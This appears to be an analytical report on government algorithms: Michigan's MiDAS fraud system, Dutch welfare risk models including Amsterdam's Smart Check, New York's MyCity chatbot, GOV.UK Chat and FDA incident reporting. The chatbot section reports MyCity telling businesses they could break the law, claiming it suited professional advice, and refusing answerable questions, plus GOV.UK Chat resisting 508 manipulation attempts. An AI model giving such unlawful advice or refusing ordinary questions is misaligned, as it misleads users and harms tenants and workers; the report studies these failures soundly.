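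Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* pieces together how MiDAS worked from court documents and interviews with lawyers, because the exact details aren't public. The system sent people a questionnaire through a mailbox on the benefits website and allowed ten days for a reply. It then notified them of the fraud charge by letter. After a 30-day appeal period, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. The agency later acknowledged that most cases between 2013 and 2015 had gone from start to finish without human review.

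Suppose a man finds a job in March and stops claiming benefits. In June, MiDAS detects a mismatch in his February records and posts a questionnaire to his old benefits account, which he has no reason to check. It then sends a letter to his old address. He may first learn of the accusation when part of his pay is missing, after the deadline to appeal has passed.

Michigan Public (2015) reports that the penalty for fraud was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. A claimant accused by the agency of receiving US$1,000 too much would face a US$4,000 penalty on top of the repayment.

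The US$47 million MiDAS system also appears to have had a major data-import error, according to records the Detroit Free Press obtained. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that, as a result, MiDAS often accused people based on incomplete information. A mismatch might have meant only that part of a person's record was missing.

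In 2014, the agency recorded more than 26,000 cases of fraud, over five times the yearly average. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a service for unemployed workers, noticed the rise at about the time the agency introduced the new system. He called it "robo-fraud".

### The state checks its own findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's automated system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 (93%) were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

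The 93% applies only to the cases the state had reviewed by then. Even if all the other 31,206 accusations had been right, which is very unlikely, the error rate for the whole group would have been 39%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the figures and a congressman's call to examine the remaining cases, which the agency later agreed to do.

A wider review, completed in August 2017, covered more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty. WKAR (2017) reports that the state reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, and said it would refund US$20.8 million. The month before, the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

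Refunds are a poor measure of the harm. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it owed a refund in only 13% of the cases it had reversed so far, because it had often not collected any of the penalty. The other people had lost no money to the agency, but they had still stood accused of fraud, in some cases for years.

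The agency had turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, a spokeswoman told Northern Express, and staff have reviewed the facts of each case since then. But Bridge Michigan later quoted a lawyer who still got daily calls about similar problems with MiDAS. In January 2024, a court approved a US$20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of less than US$7,000 each, though the Ford School reports that the plaintiffs will get back more than the agency had falsely claimed they owed.

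### Why nobody stopped the errors sooner

Both governments counted false debts and false fraud findings as successes. Australia's accounts listed every false debt as money to recover, just like a real one. In Michigan, a fivefold rise in fraud cases could look like better detection. Neither government could tell real cases from false ones without checking a sample against payslips or employers' records. In Michigan, even a random sample of 100 cases would have been enough to reveal an error rate near 93%.

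Both systems also treated silence as an admission, though the most likely explanation may be that the person never saw the letter. If a department writes to 1,000 former claimants who owe nothing, and 400 reply with complete proof, counting silence against the rest will create 600 false debts. Silence can be weak evidence of guilt, since the Michigan review found that about 70% of unappealed accusations were wrong.

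Appeals helped the people who made them but left the rule unchanged. A tribunal could cancel one Australian's debt in the same week that the system sent out thousands of letters based on the same calculation. A successful appeal against an automated decision is a reason to review every case decided by the same rule, whereas officials might reasonably correct a clerk's isolated mistake in that case alone.

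Human review would have helped only if the reviewers had been free to look for other evidence. In 2015, before the online system existed, the Australian department ran a manual version that had the same flaw, because staff still relied on the tax office figure when people didn't respond. Automation let the department repeat the flaw 20,000 times a week, but staff who had to follow the same rule would have produced the same false debts more slowly. The officers under the old practice did better because they could ask an employer when somebody had actually worked.

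### Appeals and public inquiries as evidence

An appeal examines one case closely, often with documents from both sides, so it can show exactly how a decision went wrong. It can't show how often this happens, because the people who appeal are a small and unusual group. They have to understand the decision, keep records and have the confidence to challenge a government department. Counting successful appeals would badly underestimate the number of errors in both Australia and Michigan.

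A sound ruling on a fixed rule, though, can settle many cases. If an average can't prove Amato's income in a given fortnight, it can't prove anyone else's either. When a statistical model selects people for investigation, an error in one person's score is weaker evidence of errors in other people's. The Australian tribunal's decisions were therefore unusually informative, and the government lost most of their value by treating them as exceptions.

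Public inquiries can explain why officials kept a scheme going, which appeals seldom do. The Royal Commission received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. It traced the 2014 legal advice from the lawyers who wrote it to the officials who explained it away. The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation, by contrast, had depended largely on what the departments chose to provide. But the Royal Commission began only in August 2022, after an election had changed the government and almost three years after averaging had stopped. Its conclusions about individuals are also less secure than its account of the scheme, since a later corruption investigation cleared four of the six people the Commission had referred.

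Michigan's review of old cases produced an estimate of how often the system had been wrong, which neither the appeals nor the inquiry in Australia could provide. The agency was checking its own decisions, which would normally be a reason for doubt, but agencies have little motive to exaggerate their own errors. The reported error rate of 93% is therefore more believable than a low rate would have been.

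## Scoring welfare applicants for fraud in the Netherlands

Robodebt and MiDAS decided that people owed money or had committed fraud, while two Dutch systems only selected benefit applications for staff to check. Both Dutch systems were statistical models trained on past cases. The national tax authority used one from 2013 to 2020, and the data protection authority began to look into its use of nationality only after a tip-off in 2017. Amsterdam built the other, Smart Check, tested it for bias, and stopped it after a trial on live applications in 2023.

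### The tax authority's risk model

Parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. The tax authority's benefits office pays it and reclaims it from parents who weren't entitled to it. *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), the data protection authority's decision to fine the government, describes the office's model. The model used dozens of indicators, such as the number of children, to estimate the risk that an application contained errors. Staff then manually checked the applications it selected. The office had developed the model from examples of correct and incorrect applications, according to a letter to parliament from the junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

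From March 2016 to October 2018, one of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. Applicants who were not Dutch and also matched other indicators were more likely to get a manual check. The data protection authority ruled this unlawful because the office could have managed with less intrusive data. It also found the practice discriminatory because it had no objective justification.

The model's nationality indicator applied only to people with no Dutch nationality, so a mother with Dutch and Moroccan passports would not have triggered it. Press reports nevertheless often describe the affair as discrimination against people with two nationalities. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the system still listed more than 1.4 million such people in May 2018. The office kept those records unlawfully, and staff who investigated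 organised fraud usually looked up a parent's nationalities.

After tip-offs in 2017, the office falsely told the data protection authority that it held no data on second nationalities, and it corrected the statement only in April 2019. The authority fined the office €2.75 million for all three uses of nationality. The junior minister accepted the fine and apologised to the parents. By then the office had stopped using the model.

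### What happened after a check

The way the law and officials treated any error found in a manual check ruined families, though the check itself need not harm anyone. For years, officials applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share of the fees could lose the whole year's benefit.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000 a year and the benefit covers 90% of it. She receives €9,000 and should pay the other €1,000 herself, but she has receipts for only €800 of that share. Under the all-or-nothing rule she must repay the full €9,000, whereas under a proportionate rule she would keep 90% of the €9,800 she can account for and repay €180.

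*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article reprinted by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt, and some into poverty. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. By then it had promised €30,000 to each recognised victim.

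The 35,000 includes parents whom officials found through fraud investigations that didn't depend on the model, so it is not a count of the model's errors. A fairer model would not have prevented the affair, because the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined parents with a missing receipt even if the office had picked applications at random. The nationality indicator affected which parents were ruined.

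In August 2025, the data protection authority asked the tax authority for a plan to test its selection tools against the European rules on automated decisions, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026) shows that the tax authority was still under intensified supervision in March 2026.

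### Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home. In more than half of these cases, they find nothing wrong. City officials began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. They hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications they investigated, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

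The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see how much an applicant's savings, for example, raised her score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including past benefits, income, assets, housing and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also left out postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. Applications scoring above 0.56 counted as "investigation-worthy".

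The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, points out that these cases were unusual. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

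### Four ways to measure fairness

Leaving out nationality did not make the model treat nationalities equally, since other inputs can vary with it. How unequal it was depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
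| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the second of the four measures and non-Dutch applicants worse on the other three. The city chose the third measure because it wanted each group to face an equal share of unnecessary investigations.

The figures also imply that 47% of the Dutch applications in these data were investigation-worthy, compared with 60% of the others. With such a difference, no imperfect model can be equal by every measure. If *p* is the share of a group's applications that are investigation-worthy, and PPV is the positive predictive value, then

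$$\text{share of blameless people flagged} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

If a model is equally sensitive for both groups and its flags are equally reliable, the last two factors are the same for both groups. The group with the higher *p* must then have a larger share of its innocent members flagged.

A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so the formula doesn't support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing one of these biases always increases another. But the trade-off did appear in Amsterdam when the city later narrowed the gap in wrongful flags and the gap in the reliability of the flags grew substantially.

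### Reweighting the past

In 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Staff investigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30% more often than Dutch nationals, and men 14% more often than women. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

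The city also measured its own caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, which means that some past cases counted for more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give a widely used formula:

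$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{share of cases expected if group and label were unrelated}}{\text{share of cases observed}}$$

Suppose the records contain 500 Western and 500 non-Western applicants, and 200 of the Western and 300 of the non-Western applicants are labelled investigation-worthy. If the label had nothing to do with nationality, 250 applicants in each group would have it.

| | Cases in the records | Weight of each case | Cases after weighting |
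|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer helps predict the label, so inputs that merely stand in for nationality are less useful to the model. Amsterdam may not have used this exact formula, but it raised and lowered the weights of the same four kinds of case.

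After the correction, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants in past data. In the city's tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between men and women remained. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the correction made this worse.

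Before the pilot, the city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on "almost all sensitive characteristics".

### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 new applications. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were no more likely to be right. It was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction.

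| | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First version, past applications | Men, non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted version, past applications | Men; nationality gap almost gone |
| Reweighted version, live pilot | Women (22% more often than men), Dutch nationals |

The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, stating that the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with the journalists' finding, because if the same share of flags is wrong, more flags mean more false positives. The journalists' version seems better supported, since they used the city's own counts, while the project page gives no figures.

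The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain because accounts differ on what caseworkers did during the pilot. The MIT Technology Review article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

The results on bias can fairly be called "inconclusive". Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about one applicant in ten. A difference of 22% would then mean that it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. But the city had promised to prevent discrimination, and a test that couldn't rule it out wasn't enough to keep that promise. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model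 wasn't discriminating.

### Why the correction may have failed

The model probably flagged too many people because more than half the cases in its training files deserved an investigation, which made its scores too high for ordinary applicants. This is the label shift described at the start of this report, and a higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags.

A higher threshold would not necessarily have removed the bias. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. One plausible reason is that reweighting corrects for the gap between groups in the training data, so it overcorrects if the gap among live applicants is smaller.

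Reweighting that removes a bias in the old files can create the opposite bias among live applicants, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose that in the old files the uncorrected model gives a typical blameless Western applicant 0.50 and a typical blameless non-Western applicant 0.60. Reweighting raises the first score by 0.05 and lowers the second by the same amount, so both become 0.55, just under the threshold. Among live applicants, the uncorrected model would have given both groups 0.53. The same adjustments now produce 0.58 for the Western applicant and 0.48 for the non-Western one, so the model flags only the Western applicant, although the two are equally blameless.

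Reweighting can also shift errors between groups without improving the model. Ionescu and colleagues tested it on 3,000 simulated datasets with known true answers. Reweighting made the rates of missed cases more equal, but partly by missing more cases in the group where the condition was more common. When that group was a minority, about three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness came from these extra missed cases. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the shift would not have been visible in an average.

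Their examples come from health care, where missing a case means a patient gets no help. In fraud scoring, people benefit from being missed, and the correction burdens the group it makes more likely to be flagged. In Amsterdam, that group was people with Western nationalities, including Dutch nationals, which fits the direction of the pilot's result. But the simulation used the same kind of data for training and testing, so it doesn't show that reweighting caused the reversal.

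### Fraud is recorded only where someone looked

Both Dutch systems learned from cases that officials had chosen to check, because only those cases had outcome labels. This selection can distort a model in more than one way.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people each include 50 whose applications contain errors. Officials investigate 300 people from group A and 100 from group B, chosen at random within each group, and find 15 errors in A and 5 in B. If the developers count everyone they did not investigate as error-free, group A appears to make three times as many errors. Officials who use a model trained on these records then investigate even more people in group A, and the errors they find seem to confirm the model's prediction.

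The tax authority's nationality indicator may have begun in a similar way. The authority added it because of what earlier checks had found, and the indicator then led to more frequent checks on non-Dutch applicants.

Training only on investigated cases, as Amsterdam did, avoids counting unchecked people as honest, but the result then depends on how much suspicion it took to start an investigation. Suppose caseworkers refer Dutch applicants for investigation on weak grounds and others only on strong grounds. A smaller share of the investigations of Dutch applicants will find an error, so the model will underestimate the risk for Dutch applicants and flag too many of the others.

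This may be what happened to the first version of Smart Check, since it was biased against the groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged less often. Sennay Ghebreab, a researcher the city consulted, described a different risk, that caseworkers make more mistakes about one ethnic group and the model learns those mistakes as facts. Nobody has tested which explanation is right.

The solution is to investigate some cases at random. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, a study of insurance claims, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) argue that if an insurer investigates only the claims with the highest predicted risk, the model's estimates may never approach the true fraud rates, however many claims it processes. They propose selecting claims partly at random, so that any kind of claim can be investigated.

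Random checks burden welfare applicants, most of whom have committed no fraud. According to the Pulitzer Center, the Participation Council, a committee that advised Amsterdam on welfare, wrote in a 2022 letter that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, 100 random investigations would subject about 97 innocent people to questions about their bank accounts and perhaps a home visit. A city could limit the harm by checking only documents it already holds, but it would then find fewer of the errors it wants to learn about.

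### What the documents revealed

The public knows these details about Smart Check because a reporter filed a records request in January 2023. The city sent the code and documentation immediately, but the journalists had fought for over a year to get similar material elsewhere.

Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from releasing applicants' data. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists therefore wrote their own tests and sent them to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. This let outsiders examine questions that the city had not. For example, they found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than applicants without children. A city spokesperson confirmed that the city's own analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

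The method still depended on the city's honesty and record-keeping. Officials couldn't reproduce their original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed slightly from those in the city's report. The main results matched, and Lighthouse Reports found no sign of tampering.

Cases like this also give a selective picture of public algorithms, because organisations that test their models have more results to share. Amsterdam's documents may contain an unusual amount of evidence of bias partly because the city tested for it. Rotterdam told the same journalists that it had never run the code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

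### A fairer model or no scoring at all

In late 2021, city officials presented their plan to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. It objected to treating characteristics such as age as signs of fraud, and considered it disproportionate to process so many people's data to find a small number of irregularities. It also wanted more democratic control over such systems. The developers responded by removing age and other inputs. The council, which had objected to the scoring itself, stopped taking part.

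Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, shared this view. He warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could leave a model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women. He also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

The officials' best argument was that caseworkers were already deciding whom to investigate, and the city's own figures showed that they were biased too. A model applies the same weights to everyone, and the city can test and adjust it, which is much harder with dozens of caseworkers. De Koning wanted another 12 months to improve the model.

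The two sides were partly answering different questions. If the city will investigate the same number of people either way, it matters which method makes fewer mistakes and spreads them more evenly, and more testing could settle that. If the city could instead investigate fewer people or treat errors less harshly, a model that outperforms caseworkers may still be a poor use of €500,000. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, agreed that caseworkers discriminated and said the council had always said so.

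Benefit recipients elsewhere seem to have similar doubts. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not overcome the basic objections of those affected.

Based on the pilot, the city was right not to expand Smart Check, because the benefits meant to justify it had not appeared. The pilot doesn't rule out that a scoring model could do better than caseworkers, since the threshold was probably wrong and the sample was small. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate. The city promised a report on their biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

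## Government chatbots that give official advice

Government chatbots send their answers straight to the public without an official reading them first, whereas Amsterdam's Smart Check gave its scores to city staff. New York City put a chatbot online for business owners in 2023, while the British government tested its own, GOV.UK Chat, for more than two years before opening it to the public. The US federal government launched one on 29 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

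### What New York promised

Mayor Eric Adams presented the MyCity chatbot on 16 October 2023. It used Microsoft's AI service and more than 2,000 city web pages to answer questions about running a business. The city called it a beta (a trial version) but promised "actionable and trusted information", including on how to avoid fines (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, 2023).

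At the launch, recorded in NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023), Adams said he expected the answers to be right because the city had limited its chatbot to pages it knew were accurate, while a search of the whole internet brings back misinformation. That limit removes one source of error, but the software can still pick the wrong page, and the language model can still misreport the right one, as happens with news answers. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, told owners they would never again have to go from page to page looking for information.

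### Reporters question the chatbot

Five months later, The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported how the chatbot answered ordinary business questions. The table includes a question about lockouts from Rosalind Black, a housing director at a legal aid organisation, who tested the chatbot herself after hearing about the journalists' tests.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law |
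|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or their family lives |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law from 2020 |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Are there rules on telling staff about schedule changes? | No | Yes |
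| Can a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Can a funeral business conceal its prices? | Yes | No, under federal rules |

This kind of test needs no permission, code or internal data. The tester asks a question that the law clearly settles and compares the answer with the law. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, a single wrong answer might be a fluke. One reporter had once received the correct answer about vouchers. Ten staff members at The Markup then asked the same question, and all ten got the wrong answer. If the chatbot had been right a quarter of the time, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been only about 6%.

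The tests can't show what share of all answers were wrong, because the reporters chose the questions. They also can't show whether anyone acted on a wrong answer, though a restaurant association said a business owner had already told it about errors.

Another difficulty is that the operator can change a live service between tests. A tenants' lawyer asked the chatbot whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs, and posted a screenshot of its firm "no" online. When reporters entered the same words twice, both answers were very different from the one he received, and one added that the chatbot was not a lawyer. His screenshot was the only evidence of the first answer.

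### Twenty-two months of warnings

A city spokesperson replied that the chatbot had already given thousands of people accurate answers. Engadget's *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024) reports that she also pointed to the beta label and the advice to double-check responses. Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. His chief adviser compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that had improved with time.

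The chatbot's page had a small note about possible "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The city replaced it with a more prominent warning that told users not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). A reporter then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it answered yes.

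The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would accept. In March 2025, it added information about general city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that by then the chatbot was also refusing questions it should have answered. When auditors asked about business waste, it replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. In the city's own analysis, the chatbot had failed to answer 23 of 48 questions it should have answered.

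### How the city reached 95%

The city's technology office told the auditors that more than 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate. It had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of questions in one of its records, which omitted some of the questions people had asked. Suppose people ask 1,000 questions, the record contains 900, and staff judge 860 answers accurate. The office's method gives 96%, but only 86% of the questions are known to have received an accurate answer. The auditors used all the questions asked and calculated rates of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025.

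The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. People asked about 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported this as 71% negative. The city preferred to divide the negative ratings by all questions, which gives about 2% but counts every unrated answer as satisfactory. Counting them all as unsatisfactory would give 99%. With so few ratings, the feedback is almost no evidence of how satisfied most users were, and even less of whether the answers were correct.

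The technology office told the auditors it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta. A month after the audit, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and announced he would close it to save money. The city had taken it offline by 4 February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). That was more than two years after launch and 22 months after the first published tests.

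Mamdani put the chatbot's cost at around half a million dollars, close to the nearly $600,000 that the city had reportedly spent on building its foundations. The cost of running it is unknown, and AI Now Institute (2024) told the city council that the city's main agreement with Microsoft was not public. The reporters' tests contributed to the closure, since a member of Mamdani's transition team had read about them and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving. But the closure came only after a change of mayor and a $12 billion budget gap.

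### GOV.UK Chat, one stage at a time

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website GOV.UK, built the first prototype of its chatbot in July 2023. Staff from GDS and other departments tested it first, and some deliberately tried to make it misbehave. GDS then opened it to larger groups of users and decided after each stage what to do next.

| Stage | Users | Decision afterwards |
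|---|---|---|
| Invited users, late 2023 | 1,000 invited | Keep it from the public and improve accuracy |
| Website pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 | Add clarifying questions, then test in the GOV.UK app |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | Release to all users of the app |
| Unpublicised release in the app, 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 | Launch officially on 14 May 2026 |

In the Government Digital Service's (GDS) 2023 chatbot trial, nearly 70% of the 157 people who answered a survey found the responses useful. That result alone would have made the chatbot look nearly ready. But GDS also had experts grade a sample of the answers, and they found that accuracy fell short of what GOV.UK requires, according to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). There were a few fabrications, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some other questions went unanswered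 because the relevant web page was too long for the software to process.

For the website pilot, the Government Digital Service (GDS) placed links on selected business pages and admitted people from a waiting list. GDS's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) explains that experts from HMRC, the tax authority, helped to score answers during development. Some people in the pilot got no answer because of how they had phrased a question, so GDS programmed the chatbot to ask what they meant.

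GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). GDS reported in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) that by the official launch in May, the chatbot had handled more than 15,000 questions from app users and was performing as well as in the pilot. It was still available only in the app, and tests on the website were planned for later in 2026.

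### What the 90% covers

GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the other 10% were incomplete rather than false. An omission can still be harmful, for example if an answer explains how to claim a benefit but leaves out the deadline. GDS gives one figure for all inaccurate answers, without separating the serious ones from the trivial.

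The chatbot also answers only 88% of the questions that fall within its scope. If the 90% refers to the answers it gives, about 79% of those questions get an accurate answer:

$$0.88 \times 0.90 \approx 79\%$$

The auditors' accuracy figures for New York range from 84.8% to 92.7%, and the British figure is 90%, yet New York closed its chatbot while Britain expanded access to its own. The percentages are not comparable. New York's technology office judged its own chatbot's answers and left those with "room for improvement" out of its accuracy rate, whereas GDS used subject experts as well as automated tools and counted incomplete answers as inaccurate. But GDS is also assessing its own product. Anyone with the app could test it, as the reporters did with MyCity.

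GDS reports that its filters blocked all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving inappropriate or harmful responses. That is a good result for security, but the chatbot can still answer an ordinary question politely and give the wrong tax threshold.

### An answer in the government's name

General AI assistants also get official rules wrong. Rees's *UK tax authority plans digital ambassadors to counter AI misinformation* describes AI summaries that gave businesses the wrong deadlines for value-added tax (VAT). HMRC traced the error to a website that others had copied. A business owner who doubts such an answer can check with the government, but if the answer came from the government's own chatbot, she may think she already has. In the 2023 trial, some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK.

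A user can act on a government chatbot's answer immediately. A restaurant owner who reads that she may refuse cash can put up a sign the same afternoon. With an AI-written medical note, a doctor has a chance to correct the draft before signing it.

The chatbot's answer doesn't change the law, so an inspector who sees the sign can still enforce the cash rule. In Britain, the tax authority can charge unpaid tax and penalties even if GOV.UK Chat gave wrong information, according to Polish Express' *Pomoc czy pułapka?*. This is a weak source, which wrongly describes GOV.UK Chat as the tax authority's own product, but New York is also unlikely to accept a chatbot's answer as an excuse, because its disclaimer tells people not to treat the answers as legal advice.

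In the same month as the first published tests, Kim mentioned a lawsuit over an Air Canada chatbot that had given a wrong answer about bereavement refunds. "That can't happen to government," he said. A government chatbot's mistake can be harder to put right than an airline's. An airline can pay the refund, but if a city honoured its chatbot's answer about housing vouchers, tenants who had never used the chatbot would lose a legal protection.

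The best argument for an official chatbot is that many people will otherwise ask a general one. GDS says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used assistants, though it published no figures for the comparison. If GDS is right, withholding the chatbot until it makes no mistakes would leave some people with worse answers. This argument supports a careful release like the British one, but it doesn't justify leaving a chatbot online for 22 months after reporters showed that it gave unlawful advice.

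### Why a disclaimer does little

A disclaimer applies to every answer, so it doesn't help users tell which ones are wrong. To follow New York's warning, a business owner would have had to read the pages that Kim had told her she could skip. As with Apple's news summaries, the warning protects only users who check the answers, and checking takes up most of the time the tool saves.

Links to sources make a chatbot's answers quicker to check. GOV.UK Chat puts them under its answers, while New York told users to check the links provided but often provided none. Even with a link, users can miss errors. If the software finds a page about opening a restaurant but misses the one about accepting cash, the owner can read the whole linked page without discovering the mistake.

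GDS also tries to limit what the chatbot answers. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes how the software sorts incoming messages and handles requests for advice differently from factual questions. When GOV.UK covers only part of a question, the chatbot can give a partial answer and direct the user to the closest guidance. This is more useful than a general warning because it changes the answer itself. But information and advice are hard to separate. GDS's first report gave the example of a small business asking whether it needed to charge VAT to customers in Italy, and the business would probably use the answer to set its prices whether GDS called it information or advice.

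### Mistakes that nobody reports

Suppose a landlord asks the chatbot about vouchers, reads that he can refuse them and gives the answer a thumbs-up, so the operator's records show a satisfied user. He then turns away a tenant who has never seen the chatbot and doesn't know why he thought this was legal. If she complains months later, her complaint may go to an office that has nothing to do with the chatbot. The conversation might no longer exist by then, because New York's policy was to delete chatbot data within 30 days, apart from its reviews of questions.

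The British results also suggest that satisfaction is a poor measure of correctness. Just under 65% of surveyed users were satisfied in 2023, and 64% were satisfied in the app pilot, even though accuracy had improved considerably. The second figure probably comes from only 45 people, so the survey could have missed a real change of several points. Satisfaction did rise when GDS simulated faster answers. Users can notice a ten-second wait more easily than a wrong answer, which they would recognise only if they already knew the rules.

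## Injury reports, product recalls and incident registers

Medical devices are one of the few areas where the law requires someone to report harm. By contrast, nobody has to record what happens to a tenant when a government chatbot misleads the landlord. In the United States, reports about medical devices go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also authorises devices for sale. The agency publishes the reports in a searchable database, with some details removed.

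### Who has to report an injury

A device maker usually has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within ten working days. They don't have to report malfunctions that harmed nobody. Patients and individual doctors can send reports but aren't required to.

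A report includes the name of the device, a description of the event and what happened to the patient. The maker can add the results of its own investigation. No one has to prove what caused the harm for any of this to be reported.

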